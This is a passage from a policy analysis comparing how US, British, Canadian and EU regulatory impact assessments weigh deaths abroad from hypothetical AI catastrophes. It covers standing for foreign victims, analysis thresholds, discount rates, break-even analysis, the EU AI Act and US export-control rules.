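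The government used the exception for the Clean Electricity Regulations, published in December 2024, which limit emissions from power stations. It estimated their net benefit at $14.6 billion between 2024 and 2050, more than half of the combined net benefit of the 21 regulations for which departments had put both costs and benefits in dollars. Such a result depends heavily on counting benefits to people outside Canada. If, for illustration, $40 billion of the benefits came from avoided climate damage and Canada bore 2 percent of that damage, an analysis that counted only damage to Canada would show a net cost of about $25 billion.

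The stated reason is incomplete because it explains why a Canadian emissions rule helps people in Bangladesh, but not why a guide that counts benefits to Canadians should count their gain as a benefit to Canada. The Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on Regulation*, which the guide supports, says that regulations should produce the greatest overall benefits for "current and future generations of Canadians". Reciprocity would complete the argument, since Canada gains if other countries count the damage their emissions do to Canadians. An ethical duty not to harm people abroad would also complete it, but neither argument appears in this passage of the guide.

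### Three AI disasters compared with climate change

Non-exclusion means both that a country cannot keep the benefits of its regulation to itself and that other countries cannot keep the harm out. An AI disaster can meet one condition without the other.

| Event that a Canadian rule might prevent | Can Canada keep the protection to itself? | Can other countries keep the harm out? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system that copies itself from network to network | No | Partly, by disconnecting or filtering their networks |
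| A pandemic from a pathogen designed with AI | No | Rarely, and at great cost |
| An attack on one foreign city with a stolen model | No, if the rule protects the model itself | The harm stays in one place |

The climate argument applies fairly well to a self-spreading AI system. If a Canadian rule stops a developer from accidentally releasing one, every country with vulnerable computers benefits. A government could try to keep the system out by cutting its networks off from the rest of the world, an option it doesn't have with carbon dioxide. But few would choose to, because they would lose trade, communications and access to foreign software.

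The pandemic fits best because a government can't prevent an outbreak for its own people alone, even though it can keep vaccines for them. New Zealand kept Covid-19 largely out for more than a year by closing its borders, but it is an island and the closure was expensive. Most countries could only delay a disease that spread as easily.

The port city attack shows how the two parts of the argument differ. After the attack, the harm stays mostly in one place, and Canadians can go about their lives. Beforehand, nobody knows which city the criminals will choose, and a rule that keeps them from stealing a Canadian model protects every city they might attack. Canada couldn't limit that protection to Canadians. On this reading, the first half of the argument covers even a local attack, which may be more than the Secretariat intended. A rule that made developers block dangerous requests only from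 users in Canada would be different, because Canada would have chosen to let users elsewhere make them.

The exception does not currently cover AI. The passage covers greenhouse gases, and the policy provides official values only for those. A department that wanted the same treatment for a pandemic risk would have to persuade the Secretariat to extend the exception. The two would also have to agree whether to value each death abroad at the full Canadian figure or adjust that figure for income, as the EPA did in its climate work.

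## EU guidelines and effects outside the Union

The European Commission does not define whose gains and losses count, but tells its staff to identify the people a proposal would affect, and these can include people outside the Union. An EU impact assessment could therefore cover deaths abroad from an AI catastrophe. But most EU assessments mix euros, other numbers and descriptions without combining them into a single total, so the deaths would probably be listed alongside the costs.

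The European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021) contain the basic instructions and are still current. A separate toolbox contains the detailed methods. The Commission's *Better regulation* page lists a newer edition of the toolbox, dated 1 December 2025, which replaces the *Better Regulation Toolbox* (2023). The Commission plans to revise both the guidelines and the toolbox, according to its April policy paper, *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). The changes in that paper took effect at once, but officials will phase them in until the Commission has rewritten both documents.

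### A society without stated borders

The European Commission tells staff to assess impacts "from the point of view of society as a whole", but does not say whether that society ends at the Union's borders. British and Canadian officials can look up who belongs to "UK society" or counts as "Canadians", while EU officials have no citizenship or residence test to apply.

The European Commission's *Methodologies for analysing impacts in impact assessments, evaluations, and fitness checks* (2025), a chapter of the current toolbox, includes a formula that adds up benefits and costs year by year without specifying who receives or bears them. Two officials could both apply it correctly to the same security rule for AI developers, and one could report a net cost by taking society to mean the Union while the other reports a net benefit by taking it to mean everyone.

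Transfers of money raise the same problem. The Commission reminds staff that one party's loss is sometimes another's gain, and that the two normally cancel out for society. If an EU rule moved €30 million a year in profit from a developer in California to one in Paris, the amounts would cancel out only if the Californian developer's shareholders counted as part of society. Otherwise an official would record a benefit of €30 million a year.

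Society is better read as meaning the Union. The Commission writes of the "external implications of internal policies", which would be an odd phrase if society included people in Asia. But effects on them still belong in the assessment. In its chapter on methods, the Commission gives third countries as an example of those who may experience indirect costs and benefits, meaning effects on people or bodies that a rule doesn't target. It also lists "international and national stability" among the non-monetary benefits. An official who read the instructions this way would report the deaths in the port city but leave them out of any total in euros.

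### When staff have to look abroad

In the first chapter of its guidelines, the European Commission requires staff to transparently assess and present any significant impacts on third countries. It adds that the depth of an analysis should reflect the effects a proposal may have "within and outside the EU". As written, this is stronger than the other three governments' instructions. A US agency can choose whether to report effects abroad, British officials normally leave them out, and a Canadian department includes them only as far as Canadians value them. An EU official has to cover a significant effect abroad even if no European would lose anything or pay to prevent it.

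The chapter on impact assessments is weaker, because there the European Commission asks for an analysis of the external aspects of internal policies only "when relevant". Its list of what every final report must contain includes effects on small businesses, competitiveness and fundamental rights, but not effects on third countries. An official can reconcile the two chapters by treating any significant effect abroad as relevant. But an official short of time can decide that a foreign effect isn't relevant, leave it out, and still produce a report with all the compulsory contents.

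The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews draft assessments for the Commission, could object to such an omission. A proposal normally needs a positive opinion from the Board, and after two negative opinions only the vice-president responsible for better regulation can let it proceed. Nobody outside the Commission has a comparable power. The guidelines have no legal force, so the port city's government couldn't rely on them.

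Under the April 2026 changes, staff will begin each assessment with a "matrix of key impacts" and will cover external impacts "where relevant". The European Commission reasonably wants shorter assessments of more proposals. However, an official who leaves third countries out of the matrix may never collect the evidence that would show they belong in it.

### Five tools for finding effects

European Commission staff must apply the tools linked to the requirements of the guidelines, the Commission's working methods or its political commitments, according to *EC – Better Regulation Toolbox 2021*, a summary by the Italian university LUMSA. The Commission doesn't expect them to read and apply every tool. Five tools could lead staff to consider people abroad in an assessment. Their numbers and titles here follow the index in the Commission's *Better regulation toolbox*.

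| Tool | When staff need it | Whom it could bring in from outside the Union | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| #18, Identification of impacts | In every impact assessment | Anyone a proposal affects | A choice of which effects to study further |
| #27, External trade and investment | When a proposal is likely to affect trade or investment with third countries | Foreign producers, exporters and investors | Often euros for trade flows, words for legal conflicts |
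| #29, Fundamental rights, including the promotion of equality | Always, because every report must cover these rights | People whose rights a proposal affects | Words |
| #35, Developing countries | When a proposal is likely to affect poorer countries | Residents of those countries | Mostly words, with figures if data exist |
| #36, Environmental impacts | Always, because every report must cover them | People who suffer from pollution or climate change that crosses borders | Physical quantities, and euros if a standard value exists |

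Tool #18 matters most because if staff miss an effect in this first screening, they are unlikely to consider it later. A trade official would quickly notice that a security rule raises costs for American developers, and the developers will probably complain. The dockworkers who might die in an attack years from now are unlikely to complain, because they don't know they have an interest in the rule.

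The trade tool would cover those American developers and any European importers who use the port, but it has little to do with the dockworkers' deaths.

Tool #35 comes closer. Like the British exception for foreign aid, it would apply to a port city in Bangladesh but not to one in Japan. Unlike under the British exception, EU staff consider poor countries whenever a policy is likely to affect them, whatever its purpose, so an AI security rule could qualify without being designed as aid.

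Practice seems to lag behind the guidelines. In its review of EU development co-operation, the OECD (2025) found that the EU had only "partially implemented" earlier advice to better identify how its policies affect developing countries. The OECD named impact assessments among the EU's key tools for identifying these effects.

The fundamental rights tool has the widest potential coverage, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the right to life to "everyone". But officials mainly use the Charter to check whether an EU measure itself interferes with somebody's rights. If criminals use a stolen AI model to cut off a city's water, the criminals violate the right to life, and the EU has at most failed to stop them. Staff could report that a security rule would protect that right abroad, but they would do so in words rather than as a monetary value. The European Commission gives fundamental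 rights as an example of something hard to express in money.

Officials can more easily put a euro value on environmental harm to the whole world. In its 2021 infrastructure guidance, the Commission recommended carbon values that rise from €80 a tonne in 2020 to €800 in 2050, in 2016 prices. Like the British figures, these reflect the cost of meeting a climate goal. An assessment of an AI rule could therefore put a price on the emissions from extra computing, which harm people everywhere, but not on the deaths in the port city.

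### How deaths abroad compete with euros

The European Commission proposes laws where the benefits are likely to outweigh the costs, and it notes that this applies whether staff have quantified the effects or only described them. A rule with €60 million in costs could meet this test even if staff described the deaths it would prevent without quantifying them.

Staff can compare such different things using multi-criteria analysis, in which they score each policy option on several criteria, give each criterion a weight and rank the options. The criteria can stay in their original units, such as euros, tonnes or a probability of illness. The European Commission describes most impact assessments as a blend of this method and cost-benefit analysis. It suggests giving the economic, social and environmental dimensions equal weight at first, then dividing each dimension's weight among its criteria.

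Suppose staff compare two rules for European AI developers. The narrow rule makes them block dangerous requests from users in the Union. The wide rule makes them protect their models from theft, which costs more but also prevents attacks abroad. The economic dimension has two criteria, compliance cost and competitiveness, and the social dimension has two, deaths inside the Union and deaths outside it. Each of these four criteria then has a weight of one-sixth. Staff score each criterion from 0 for the worse option to 1 for the better one. If the rules differ only in compliance cost and deaths abroad, their total scores are equal.

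If somebody adds jobs and privacy to the social dimension, and both rules do equally well on them, the weight on deaths abroad falls to one-twelfth while the weight on compliance cost stays at one-sixth. The narrow rule then wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much foreign lives matter. The number of deaths prevented may also have no effect on the result, because the better option scores 1 on this scale whether it prevents four deaths abroad or 4,000.

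Careful staff would notice both problems. The Commission asks them to test how the ranking changes when they alter the weights or drop a criterion. They may also give one dimension more weight than another if they have strong ethical, scientific, institutional or legal arguments. An official who wanted to give deaths abroad more weight would probably look for a legal argument in the EU treaties.

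### What the treaties require

Article 208 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Union to "take account of the objectives of development cooperation" in policies that are likely to affect developing countries, a principle known as policy coherence for development. The main objective is to reduce and eventually end poverty. A blackout that kills tens of thousands of people in a poor city would make poverty worse, so the article is relevant to an AI rule. But the article does not require the Union to estimate harm, and a paragraph on poverty in an impact assessment would probably satisfy it.

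Article 21 of the Treaty on European Union covers rich countries too. It lists objectives for the Union's dealings with the rest of the world, including strengthening international security and helping populations that face "natural or man-made disasters". The Union must pursue these objectives in its foreign policy and in the external aspects of its other policies. An AI catastrophe in Japan would be a man-made disaster. But the article doesn't mention impact assessments, and it leaves the EU institutions to balance a long list of aims that often conflict.

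A court came closest to requiring an assessment of harm abroad in a case about the EU's trade agreement with Morocco. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled for the Front Polisario, Western Sahara's independence movement. It held that before approving the agreement, the Council, which represents national governments, should have examined whether producing goods for export would harm the territory's people or violate their rights. The Court of Justice overturned the judgment a year later, finding that the agreement didn't apply to Western Sahara and that the movement therefore couldn't bring the case. It didn't decide whether the Council had a duty to examine the harm.

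The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took a similar view of a trade agreement with Vietnam. She concluded in 2016 that the Commission had committed maladministration by not assessing the agreement's effects on human rights in advance. Her findings don't bind the Commission. Both disputes also concerned agreements with or about a particular foreign territory, where a duty to consider effects abroad is much easier to argue than for a rule on AI developers in Paris.

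The treaties require the Commission to take people abroad into account, but probably do not require it to estimate how an internal rule would affect them. The guidelines give a firmer instruction to assess significant effects on third countries, but nobody outside the Commission can enforce the guidelines.

### The AI Act assessment of 2021

The Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had rejected a first draft in December 2020 and approved a revised one in March 2021. Officials compared a voluntary label, rules for particular sectors and general rules of varying breadth. They preferred binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

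Most of the numbers in the assessment are costs.

| Who pays | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Supplier of an average high-risk system worth €170,000 | €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements |
| The same supplier, for checks that the system complies | Another €3,000 to €7,500 |
| Business using a high-risk system | €5,000 to €8,000 a year for human oversight |
| All suppliers together | €100 million to €500 million by 2025 |

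These figures apply to systems on the European market, wherever the supplier is based. A Californian company selling recruitment software in Spain would face the same requirements as a Spanish one. The Commission did not separate foreign suppliers' costs from European suppliers' costs, so it counted costs to some foreign owners, much as US agencies did under the 2003 Circular.

The Commission expected fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, more legal certainty for businesses and more trust in AI, but it had no euro value for these benefits to compare with the costs of €100 million to €500 million. So the assessment contains no net benefit figure that could have included or excluded foreign lives. Third countries appear in it mainly as competitors in AI, as sources of products sold in Europe and as possible partners on technical standards.

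The proposal did address accidents that could kill many people. Its list of high-risk uses included AI components that keep road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity safe, because a failure could endanger people's lives and health "at large scale". The harm in the port city is similar, but the listing was meant for a European water company whose AI system fails, not for criminals in Asia with a model stolen from a European developer. The assessment gives no probability or death toll for a catastrophe in either place.

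The Act applies mainly to companies that offer AI systems in the Union and to those whose systems produce results that people use there, so most of it does not apply to a French company that sells a system only in Kenya. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to stop European companies from selling abroad the AI systems that the Act bans at home, but negotiators left this out of the final law. Anyone assessing that amendment would have had to consider victims outside the Union, because almost nobody else stood to gain from it.

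### Duties that nobody seems to have assessed

The Parliament and the Council added the part of the AI Act that matters most for catastrophes, the duties for general-purpose models, during the negotiations that ended in December 2023. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific duties for these models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, mention major accidents, help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

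Developers must assess these systemic risks "at Union level". A developer could satisfy that wording by studying only what its model might do in Europe. This limit may make little practical difference, since a model that could black out an Asian port could also black out Rotterdam, and protecting the model from theft makes both ports safer. It would matter when the danger is much greater outside Europe, for example if a model is good at attacking an old type of control system that Europe no longer uses.

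No EU institution appears to have published an impact assessment of these duties. The Commission's 2021 figures predate the duties and so don't cover them. In a 2016 agreement, the Parliament and the Council promised to assess their own substantial amendments when they considered it appropriate and necessary. The Commission says the Parliament used to do this occasionally but has stopped, and the Council has never done it. The Commission was writing about EU laws in general and has an interest in blaming the other two, but its account fits what happened with the AI Act.

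A missing assessment doesn't make the duties unlawful. In 2019 the Court of Justice rejected a Czech challenge to a firearms directive that the Commission had proposed without one. The judges said an assessment should normally take place if a proposal is likely to have significant effects, but the institutions can do without one if they have enough information from other sources.

The Commission now wants the Parliament and the Council to fill in a short template for each substantial amendment. The template covers the amendment's costs and benefits, the people and businesses affected, and the effects on competitiveness and innovation. The people affected could include people outside the EU. But the Commission's suggested calculation method is for costs and savings, so the first official figures for general-purpose AI models would probably cover paperwork and testing rather than deaths.

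### The AI omnibus of 2026

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a single law that amends several others, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026). It postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

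The Commission proposed the law in November 2025 with a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment. The guidelines allow this if staff cannot produce an assessment in time, provided they publish cost estimates and the evidence behind the proposal within three months. The Commission has since raised the minimum for the most urgent proposals to include a cost-benefit analysis and a check against climate goals. Neither the original minimum nor the new one mentions effects on countries outside the EU.

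The working document dealt mostly with savings for businesses and public authorities. Those are easy to estimate, such as what a supplier saves by spending €7,000 on a system 16 months later. But the delay also means 16 months without the protection that the requirements would have given. The Commission had never estimated the value of that protection in euros, so a postponement can look like a pure financial gain. The working document couldn't cover the bans because they weren't in the Commission's proposal.

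The delay probably adds little to the risk of an attack like the one on the port city. The postponed requirements mostly protect people in the Union from systems used there, and the omnibus didn't postpone the duties on systemic risk. If the Commission proposed to relax those duties, staff following the guidelines would have to ask whether that would put people outside the Union in more danger, and would have no earlier estimate to start from.

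## Other requirements that can keep a catastrophe out of an analysis

Even if a government gave everyone in the port city full standing, counting a death there as much as a death at home, its assessment of a model-security rule could still leave out the attack. Officials first have to do an analysis at all. They then have to show that the rule would prevent the deaths, look far enough ahead to include them, and assign a probability to an event that has never happened. The same requirements apply to deaths at home, but some are harder to meet for deaths abroad.

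### Rules that need no full analysis

In the United States, a rule about a catastrophe can pass with very little analysis if it falls below the $100 million threshold. Clark (2025), then acting head of OIRA, wrote in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* that Circular A-4 "more formally applies" above that amount, although its principles are also relevant to smaller significant rules. OMB compares benefits and costs with the threshold separately instead of adding them together.

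The rule prevents four expected deaths a year in the port city, a benefit of $40 million a year at $10 million a death. If it costs developers $60 million a year, neither figure reaches the $100 million threshold, and the agency may not have to do a full analysis, even though the attack the rule is meant to prevent could kill 40,000 people.

That calculation assumes that deaths abroad count towards the threshold. Executive Order 12866 refers to an annual effect "on the economy", which most readers would take to mean the American economy. If only the 200 American victims count, the expected benefit falls to $200,000 a year. OIRA can still classify the rule as significant if it raises "novel legal or policy issues". The agency would then have to submit the rule for review with some assessment of costs and benefits, but not the full analysis.

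British and Canadian thresholds depend on cost, regardless of where the victims live. Under the Better Regulation Framework as revised in 2023, a British measure generally needs a full impact assessment and independent scrutiny only if it changes businesses' direct costs by more than £10 million a year. Canada's threshold for expressing effects in dollars is far lower, at $1 million.

The United States also exempts some rules from review regardless of their cost. As Clark explained, Executive Order 12866 does not cover rules that "pertain to a military or foreign affairs function", and the head of OIRA can exempt other categories. A rule meant to protect people abroad is more likely to count as foreign affairs, so this exemption disadvantages foreign victims more than domestic ones. It could cover a rule on selling a weapons system with built-in AI, but rules on importing or exporting "non-defense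 articles and services" still need review. Most AI chips and models are commercial products, so this exemption would not cover a rule on exporting a commercial chatbot's weights, for example.

### Two AI rules from the Commerce Department

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, proposed that developers of the most powerful AI models report to it every three months. The proposal covered companies that planned to train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations or owned very large computing clusters. They would have had to describe how they protected their models from theft and what their safety tests had found.

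The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to be affected and estimated that the paperwork would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million. The bureau explained why the government needed the information, but seems to have published no estimate of the deaths or losses that reporting might prevent. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal, and the bureau never finalized the proposal.

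The much bigger "diffusion rule" of January 2025 required licences to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, with exceptions for close allies, and extended controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models. The bureau issued it without first asking for public comment, as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows. The Act's exemption is separate from the one in Executive Order 12866, which would not have covered a rule on commercial chips.

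The bureau warned that advanced models could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out powerful cyberattacks. But its numbers mostly covered licence applications, and it apparently put no dollar value on the attacks it hoped to prevent. Because its analysts didn't estimate victims anywhere, they never had to decide whether to count a victim in Asia.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind it and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. It did not estimate how much rescinding the rule would raise the risk of an attack. An announcement that an agency won't enforce a rule can change what companies do as much as a new rule can, but it comes with no cost-benefit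 analysis.

### The White House accord

A government can avoid the analysis by asking companies to act voluntarily. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies are not legally required to follow it.

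Clark's definition of a regulatory action includes some guidance documents, but the action has to come from an agency and apply generally. The accord is a promise by six named companies, which is neither a rule nor guidance, so no agency had to estimate what it would cost or whom it would protect. Canada similarly issued a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI in September 2023. The code wasn't a regulation, so Canada's requirement to analyse every regulatory proposal didn't apply.

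Voluntary promises can also reduce the benefits credited to a later rule by changing its baseline. Suppose the six companies would have a 90 percent chance of keeping adequate controls anyway. An analyst could then credit a rule that made the same controls compulsory with only a tenth of the protection, so the expected deaths it prevents each year would fall from four to 0.4. The rule's costs would shrink in the same way, which is fair. But the result depends on how far the analyst trusts the promises, and a company that opposes the rule has a reason to say it would keep them. Clark allows an agency to deal with this by using two baselines, one in which the companies honour the accord and one in which they stop.

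### Connecting a rule to a death

To claim that a regulation would prevent an expected four deaths a year, an analyst has to multiply several guesses. The calculation for the port city might look like this, using invented numbers.

| Step | Assumed chance |
|---|---|
| Without the rule, criminals steal the model in a given year | 2 in 100 |
| The rule would have stopped the theft | 1 in 2 |
| The thieves try to use the model for a mass attack | 1 in 20 |
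| The attack works and kills 40,000 people | 1 in 5 |

The product is one in 10,000. That figure is also too high if the thieves could get an equally capable model elsewhere. If they could three times out of four, the rule would prevent one expected death a year instead of four.

Canada has the most explicit test for such a chain. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wants "strong empirical evidence" linking a regulation to its indirect effects before a department tries to put a dollar value on them. It decides case by case whether the figures belong in the main part of the analysis or in a separate chapter. It warns that effects become harder to quantify with each step that separates them from the regulation.

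A department could avoid the test by how it words the regulation's objective. The Secretariat treats an effect as direct if it comes from the regulation's intended outcome. Preventing deaths is arguably a direct benefit of a security regulation meant to stop criminals from killing people with stolen models, but it is an indirect benefit if the regulation is meant to protect developers' trade secrets. The Secretariat could object that four uncertain steps make the effect indirect whatever the objective. Its other definition, which refers to second-round effects as industries adjust, doesn't settle the matter.

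Clark wanted US agencies to include "any important ancillary or indirect effects", without a special standard of proof for them. But he also told agencies not to assume that a single policy fixes the problem it addresses. He added that information about safety practices makes nobody safer by itself, though it may lead companies to adopt better ones. An agency that claims the benefit of those practices also has to count their cost. For the 2024 reporting proposal, the bureau could not have weighed thousands of lives saved against only 5,000 hours of paperwork, because saving those lives would depend on security improvements that companies would have to pay for.

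The UK government asks for a "theory of change", an explanation of how a proposal will produce its intended results. An official could set out the four steps above as a theory of change and support each with the best evidence available. This is probably easier than meeting the Canadian test, since an explanation can rest on reasoning and analogy as well as data. The EU's requirements are fairly close to those of the United States. Staff have to look at indirect effects but don't need a particular kind of proof to quantify them.

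No government formally asks for better evidence when the victims are foreign, but in practice the evidence is harder to get. Officials can inspect their own country's water and power systems and ask local hospitals how long they could run without electricity. They would need another government's help to learn the same about the port city. In Canada, a department also has to find out what Canadians would pay to prevent deaths abroad, a step that isn't required for deaths at home.

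Canada and the United States differ on whether to credit protection to a regulation or to the statute behind it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat excludes costs and benefits that come from the enabling legislation. If Parliament required developers to secure their models and a regulation specified the security measures, the analysis would cover only what the specification added. Clark told US agencies to compare the first rule under a new statute with a world in which the statute doesn't exist. A US agency could then credit the rule with the whole reduction in risk, including any part that protected people abroad.

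### Ten years or longer

British officials normally assess a regulation over 10 years, although the UK government's general rule is to cover a proposal's whole lifetime. A harm that the regulation would prevent in year 40 adds nothing to a standard 10-year appraisal. Canada treats 10 years as a minimum, and its Treasury Board Secretariat wants a period long enough for the main costs and benefits to appear but short enough that the forecast "remains credible". The Secretariat lists technological progress among the factors to consider when choosing the period. Clark set no number of years for US agencies and asked only that they cover all important effects. EU staff also have no single fixed period for all proposals.

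Short analysis periods most disadvantage rules with high initial costs. Suppose developers spend $100 million once on secure data centres, which then prevent expected losses of $8 million a year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are worth $68 million over 10 years, which is less than the rule costs, and $185 million over 40 years, which is more.

The Secretariat mentions a recommendation to continue the analysis at least until the benefits have caught up with the costs, which would help here. In this example, that takes 16 years at a 3 percent discount rate and 31 years at 7 percent. Few people would trust a forecast of AI security 31 years ahead. A department would have to choose between stopping the analysis before the benefits catch up and using a forecast it can't defend.

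The period an analysis covers doesn't depend on where the victims live. It also matters less for AI than for climate change, because somebody could steal a powerful model and use it next year. A ten-year analysis would include most of the harm expected by an official who thinks the danger will mostly come within a decade, but it would leave out nearly all of the harm that worries someone who thinks society will slowly lose control of AI systems over several decades.

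### The value today of a harm in year 40

Analysts give costs and benefits less weight the later they occur. They divide a loss in year *t* by (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>, where *r* is the annual discount rate. The table applies this formula to a loss of 1 billion, in each country's own currency, 40 years from now.

| Rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| US, 3% | $307 million |
| US, 7% | $67 million |
| Canada, 7% | $67 million |
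| EU, 3% | €307 million |
| UK guidance of February 2026, 3.5% and then 3% after year 30 | £265 million |
| The same guidance for deaths and health, 1.5% and then 1.286% | £563 million |
| UK review of June 2026, 3% and then 2.5% | £322 million |
| The same review for "social insurance", 1.5% and then 1% | £579 million |

US agencies must show results at both discount rates, so readers would see $307 million beside $67 million. Canadian departments have usually used 7 percent in recent analyses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat allows a lower social rate when effects occur over 50 years or more, or when a regulation mainly affects private consumption, but departments must still report the result at the higher rate. A single harm in year 40 would not meet the 50-year condition.

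The British discount rates changed this year. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) builds the 3.5 percent rate from three parts: 0.5 percentage points for impatience, 2 for expected growth in people's incomes, and 1 for "catastrophic risk", meaning unpredictable events that appraisals don't normally include. The third part fits poorly with a rule meant to prevent catastrophes. It makes sense to value a new road's benefits a little less because a disaster might wipe them out, but it makes much less sense to value protection against disaster a little less because disasters happen.

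HM Treasury commissioned an independent review, and Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended 3 percent for the first 30 years. They assumed slower income growth, 1.5 percent a year instead of 2, but gave it more weight, multiplying it by 1.25. They then took off half a point because the possibility of rare disasters makes it more valuable to save for the future:

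0.5 + (1.25 × 1.5) − 0.5 = 1.875 percent

They rounded this to 2 percent after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. Finally, they added one percentage point because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well. This addition equals the Treasury's old allowance for catastrophes, but they justified it differently.

The government has since lowered the headline rate from 3.5 to 3 percent, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) dates the Treasury's formal response to October 28. If the rate stays at 3 percent throughout, a £1 billion loss in year 40 is worth £307 million today. If it instead drops to 2.5 percent after year 30, as the review recommended, the loss is worth £322 million.

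Freeman and Groom also wanted to end the separate discount rate for health. Analysts would instead convert deaths into money, let the value of each grow over time, and discount it at the ordinary rate. Freeman and Groom considered growth of 2 percent a year an acceptable default. At that rate, deaths in year 40 worth £1 billion at today's values would be valued at £2.2 billion, which is £711 million after discounting. The figure under the February guidance is £563 million, so their change would slightly help a rule that prevents deaths far in the future.

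### Insurance against a British disaster

Freeman and Groom's most interesting recommendation for AI is a lower "social insurance" rate for projects that protect society from severe shocks and so bring the greatest benefits when people are poorest. Their examples include pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. A department would have to persuade HM Treasury, which would grant the lower rate only in exceptional cases.

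A rule against an AI attack that blacked out Britain would fit this description well. A rule against the port city attack would not, because most British residents would be about as well off after the attack as before. So even if the Green Book gave the city's people standing, officials would probably discount the harm to them at the ordinary rate. A loss in year 40 would then be valued at £322 million instead of £579 million. A pandemic that began in the port city and reached Britain could still qualify.

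In *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for British actuaries, welcomed the idea and extended it to flood defences and critical infrastructure. It also wanted appraisals of transformational projects to use scenario analysis and stress tests, though it admitted that consistent methods would be hard to develop. Freeman and Groom accepted that discounting has limits too, and thought that "real options" methods, which put a value on keeping choices open, handle irreversible losses such as extinction better than a discount rate does.

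HM Treasury allows a different discount rate for a project's effects on people in other countries, since those countries may grow faster or face different risks. But this allowance is in its advice on foreign aid, and an AI security rule would not normally count as foreign aid.

### Very small probabilities

The UK government tells officials to consider the chances of different outcomes and to include the cost of risks that may materialise. It also requires them to reduce their estimates of benefits to correct for optimism bias, because people who propose projects tend to exaggerate what those projects will achieve. This correction is sensible for a railway, but officials could easily underestimate the benefits of reducing a tail risk, which is a very unlikely event with very large effects. They may leave out the worst outcomes because they find them hard to imagine.

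The choice between an average and a middle estimate can matter more than any of this. Suppose three experts estimate how much a rule lowers the yearly chance of the port city attack, and their estimates are one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The rule would prevent an expected four deaths a year on the middle estimate and about 15 on the average. The highest estimate accounts for nine-tenths of the average. At $10 million a death, the yearly benefit is $40 million on the middle estimate and $147 million on the average, and the latter is enough to pass the American threshold for a full analysis if foreign deaths count.

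Clark told agencies to present important uncertainties, for example by stating how probable an effect is. The 2003 Circular requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with effects above $1 billion a year. Agencies usually do this by calculating the result thousands of times, with different possible values for each uncertain number. This method would suit an AI catastrophe better than a single estimate, but few AI rules would reach $1 billion in expected effects on Americans. In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to test how the result changes under other plausible assumptions once a rule's costs reach $1 million a year.

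### Break-even analysis

If nobody can defend a probability estimate, an agency can ask how large the benefit would have to be to justify the rule's cost. The 2003 Circular recommends this break-even (or threshold) analysis when benefits that an agency can't quantify are likely to be important. The US Department of Homeland Security has often used it for rules against terrorism, where the likelihood of an attack is similarly hard to estimate.

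For an AI rule, the answer depends heavily on whose harms are counted. Suppose a security rule costs $300 million a year and could prevent the port city attack, which would kill 200 Americans and 39,800 other people. If deaths are the only loss and each American death is valued at $10 million, the rule breaks even at these reductions in the yearly chance of an attack.

| Foreign weight | Loss if the attack happens | Break-even reduction in yearly chance |
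|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 billion | 15 percentage points |
| 0.2 | $81.6 billion | About 1 in 270 |
| 1 | $400 billion | About 1 in 1,300 |

If harms abroad get a weight of 0, no reasonable official would approve the rule on these grounds, because it would have to remove a risk so high that the attack would be expected within a few years. At full weight, the official has to seriously consider whether the rule cuts the chance of an attack by about one in 1,300 a year. Break-even analysis doesn't require knowing the probability of an attack, but it still leaves out harms to people without standing. A US agency could put the full table in its separate report on effects abroad, which might inform the decision better than a single uncertain number.

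British officials can calculate a switching value for a probability as well as for an unpriced security benefit. If they estimated that a rule would reduce the probability of an attack by one in 10,000, and it needed a reduction of one in 20,000 to break even, they could report that the rule would still pass if they had overestimated its effect by a factor of two. That margin is small for an AI attack, where experts' estimates may differ by a factor of 1,000.

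### Deaths without a dollar value

An agency can also decide that a benefit is too uncertain to value in money, even if it goes to Americans. When the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its gas turbine rule, Mondaq reports, it argued that dollar figures for avoided illness and death had made the benefits seem more certain than the evidence supported. It still estimated that the rule would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 15 to 296 tons in 2032.

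An official could use this argument, like OMB's argument about carbon, against a dollar figure for AI deaths, at home or abroad. But for AI, an agency has no good equivalent of a ton of pollution to report instead. It could count the developers that meet a security standard, but readers couldn't tell from that number how many people the rule might save.

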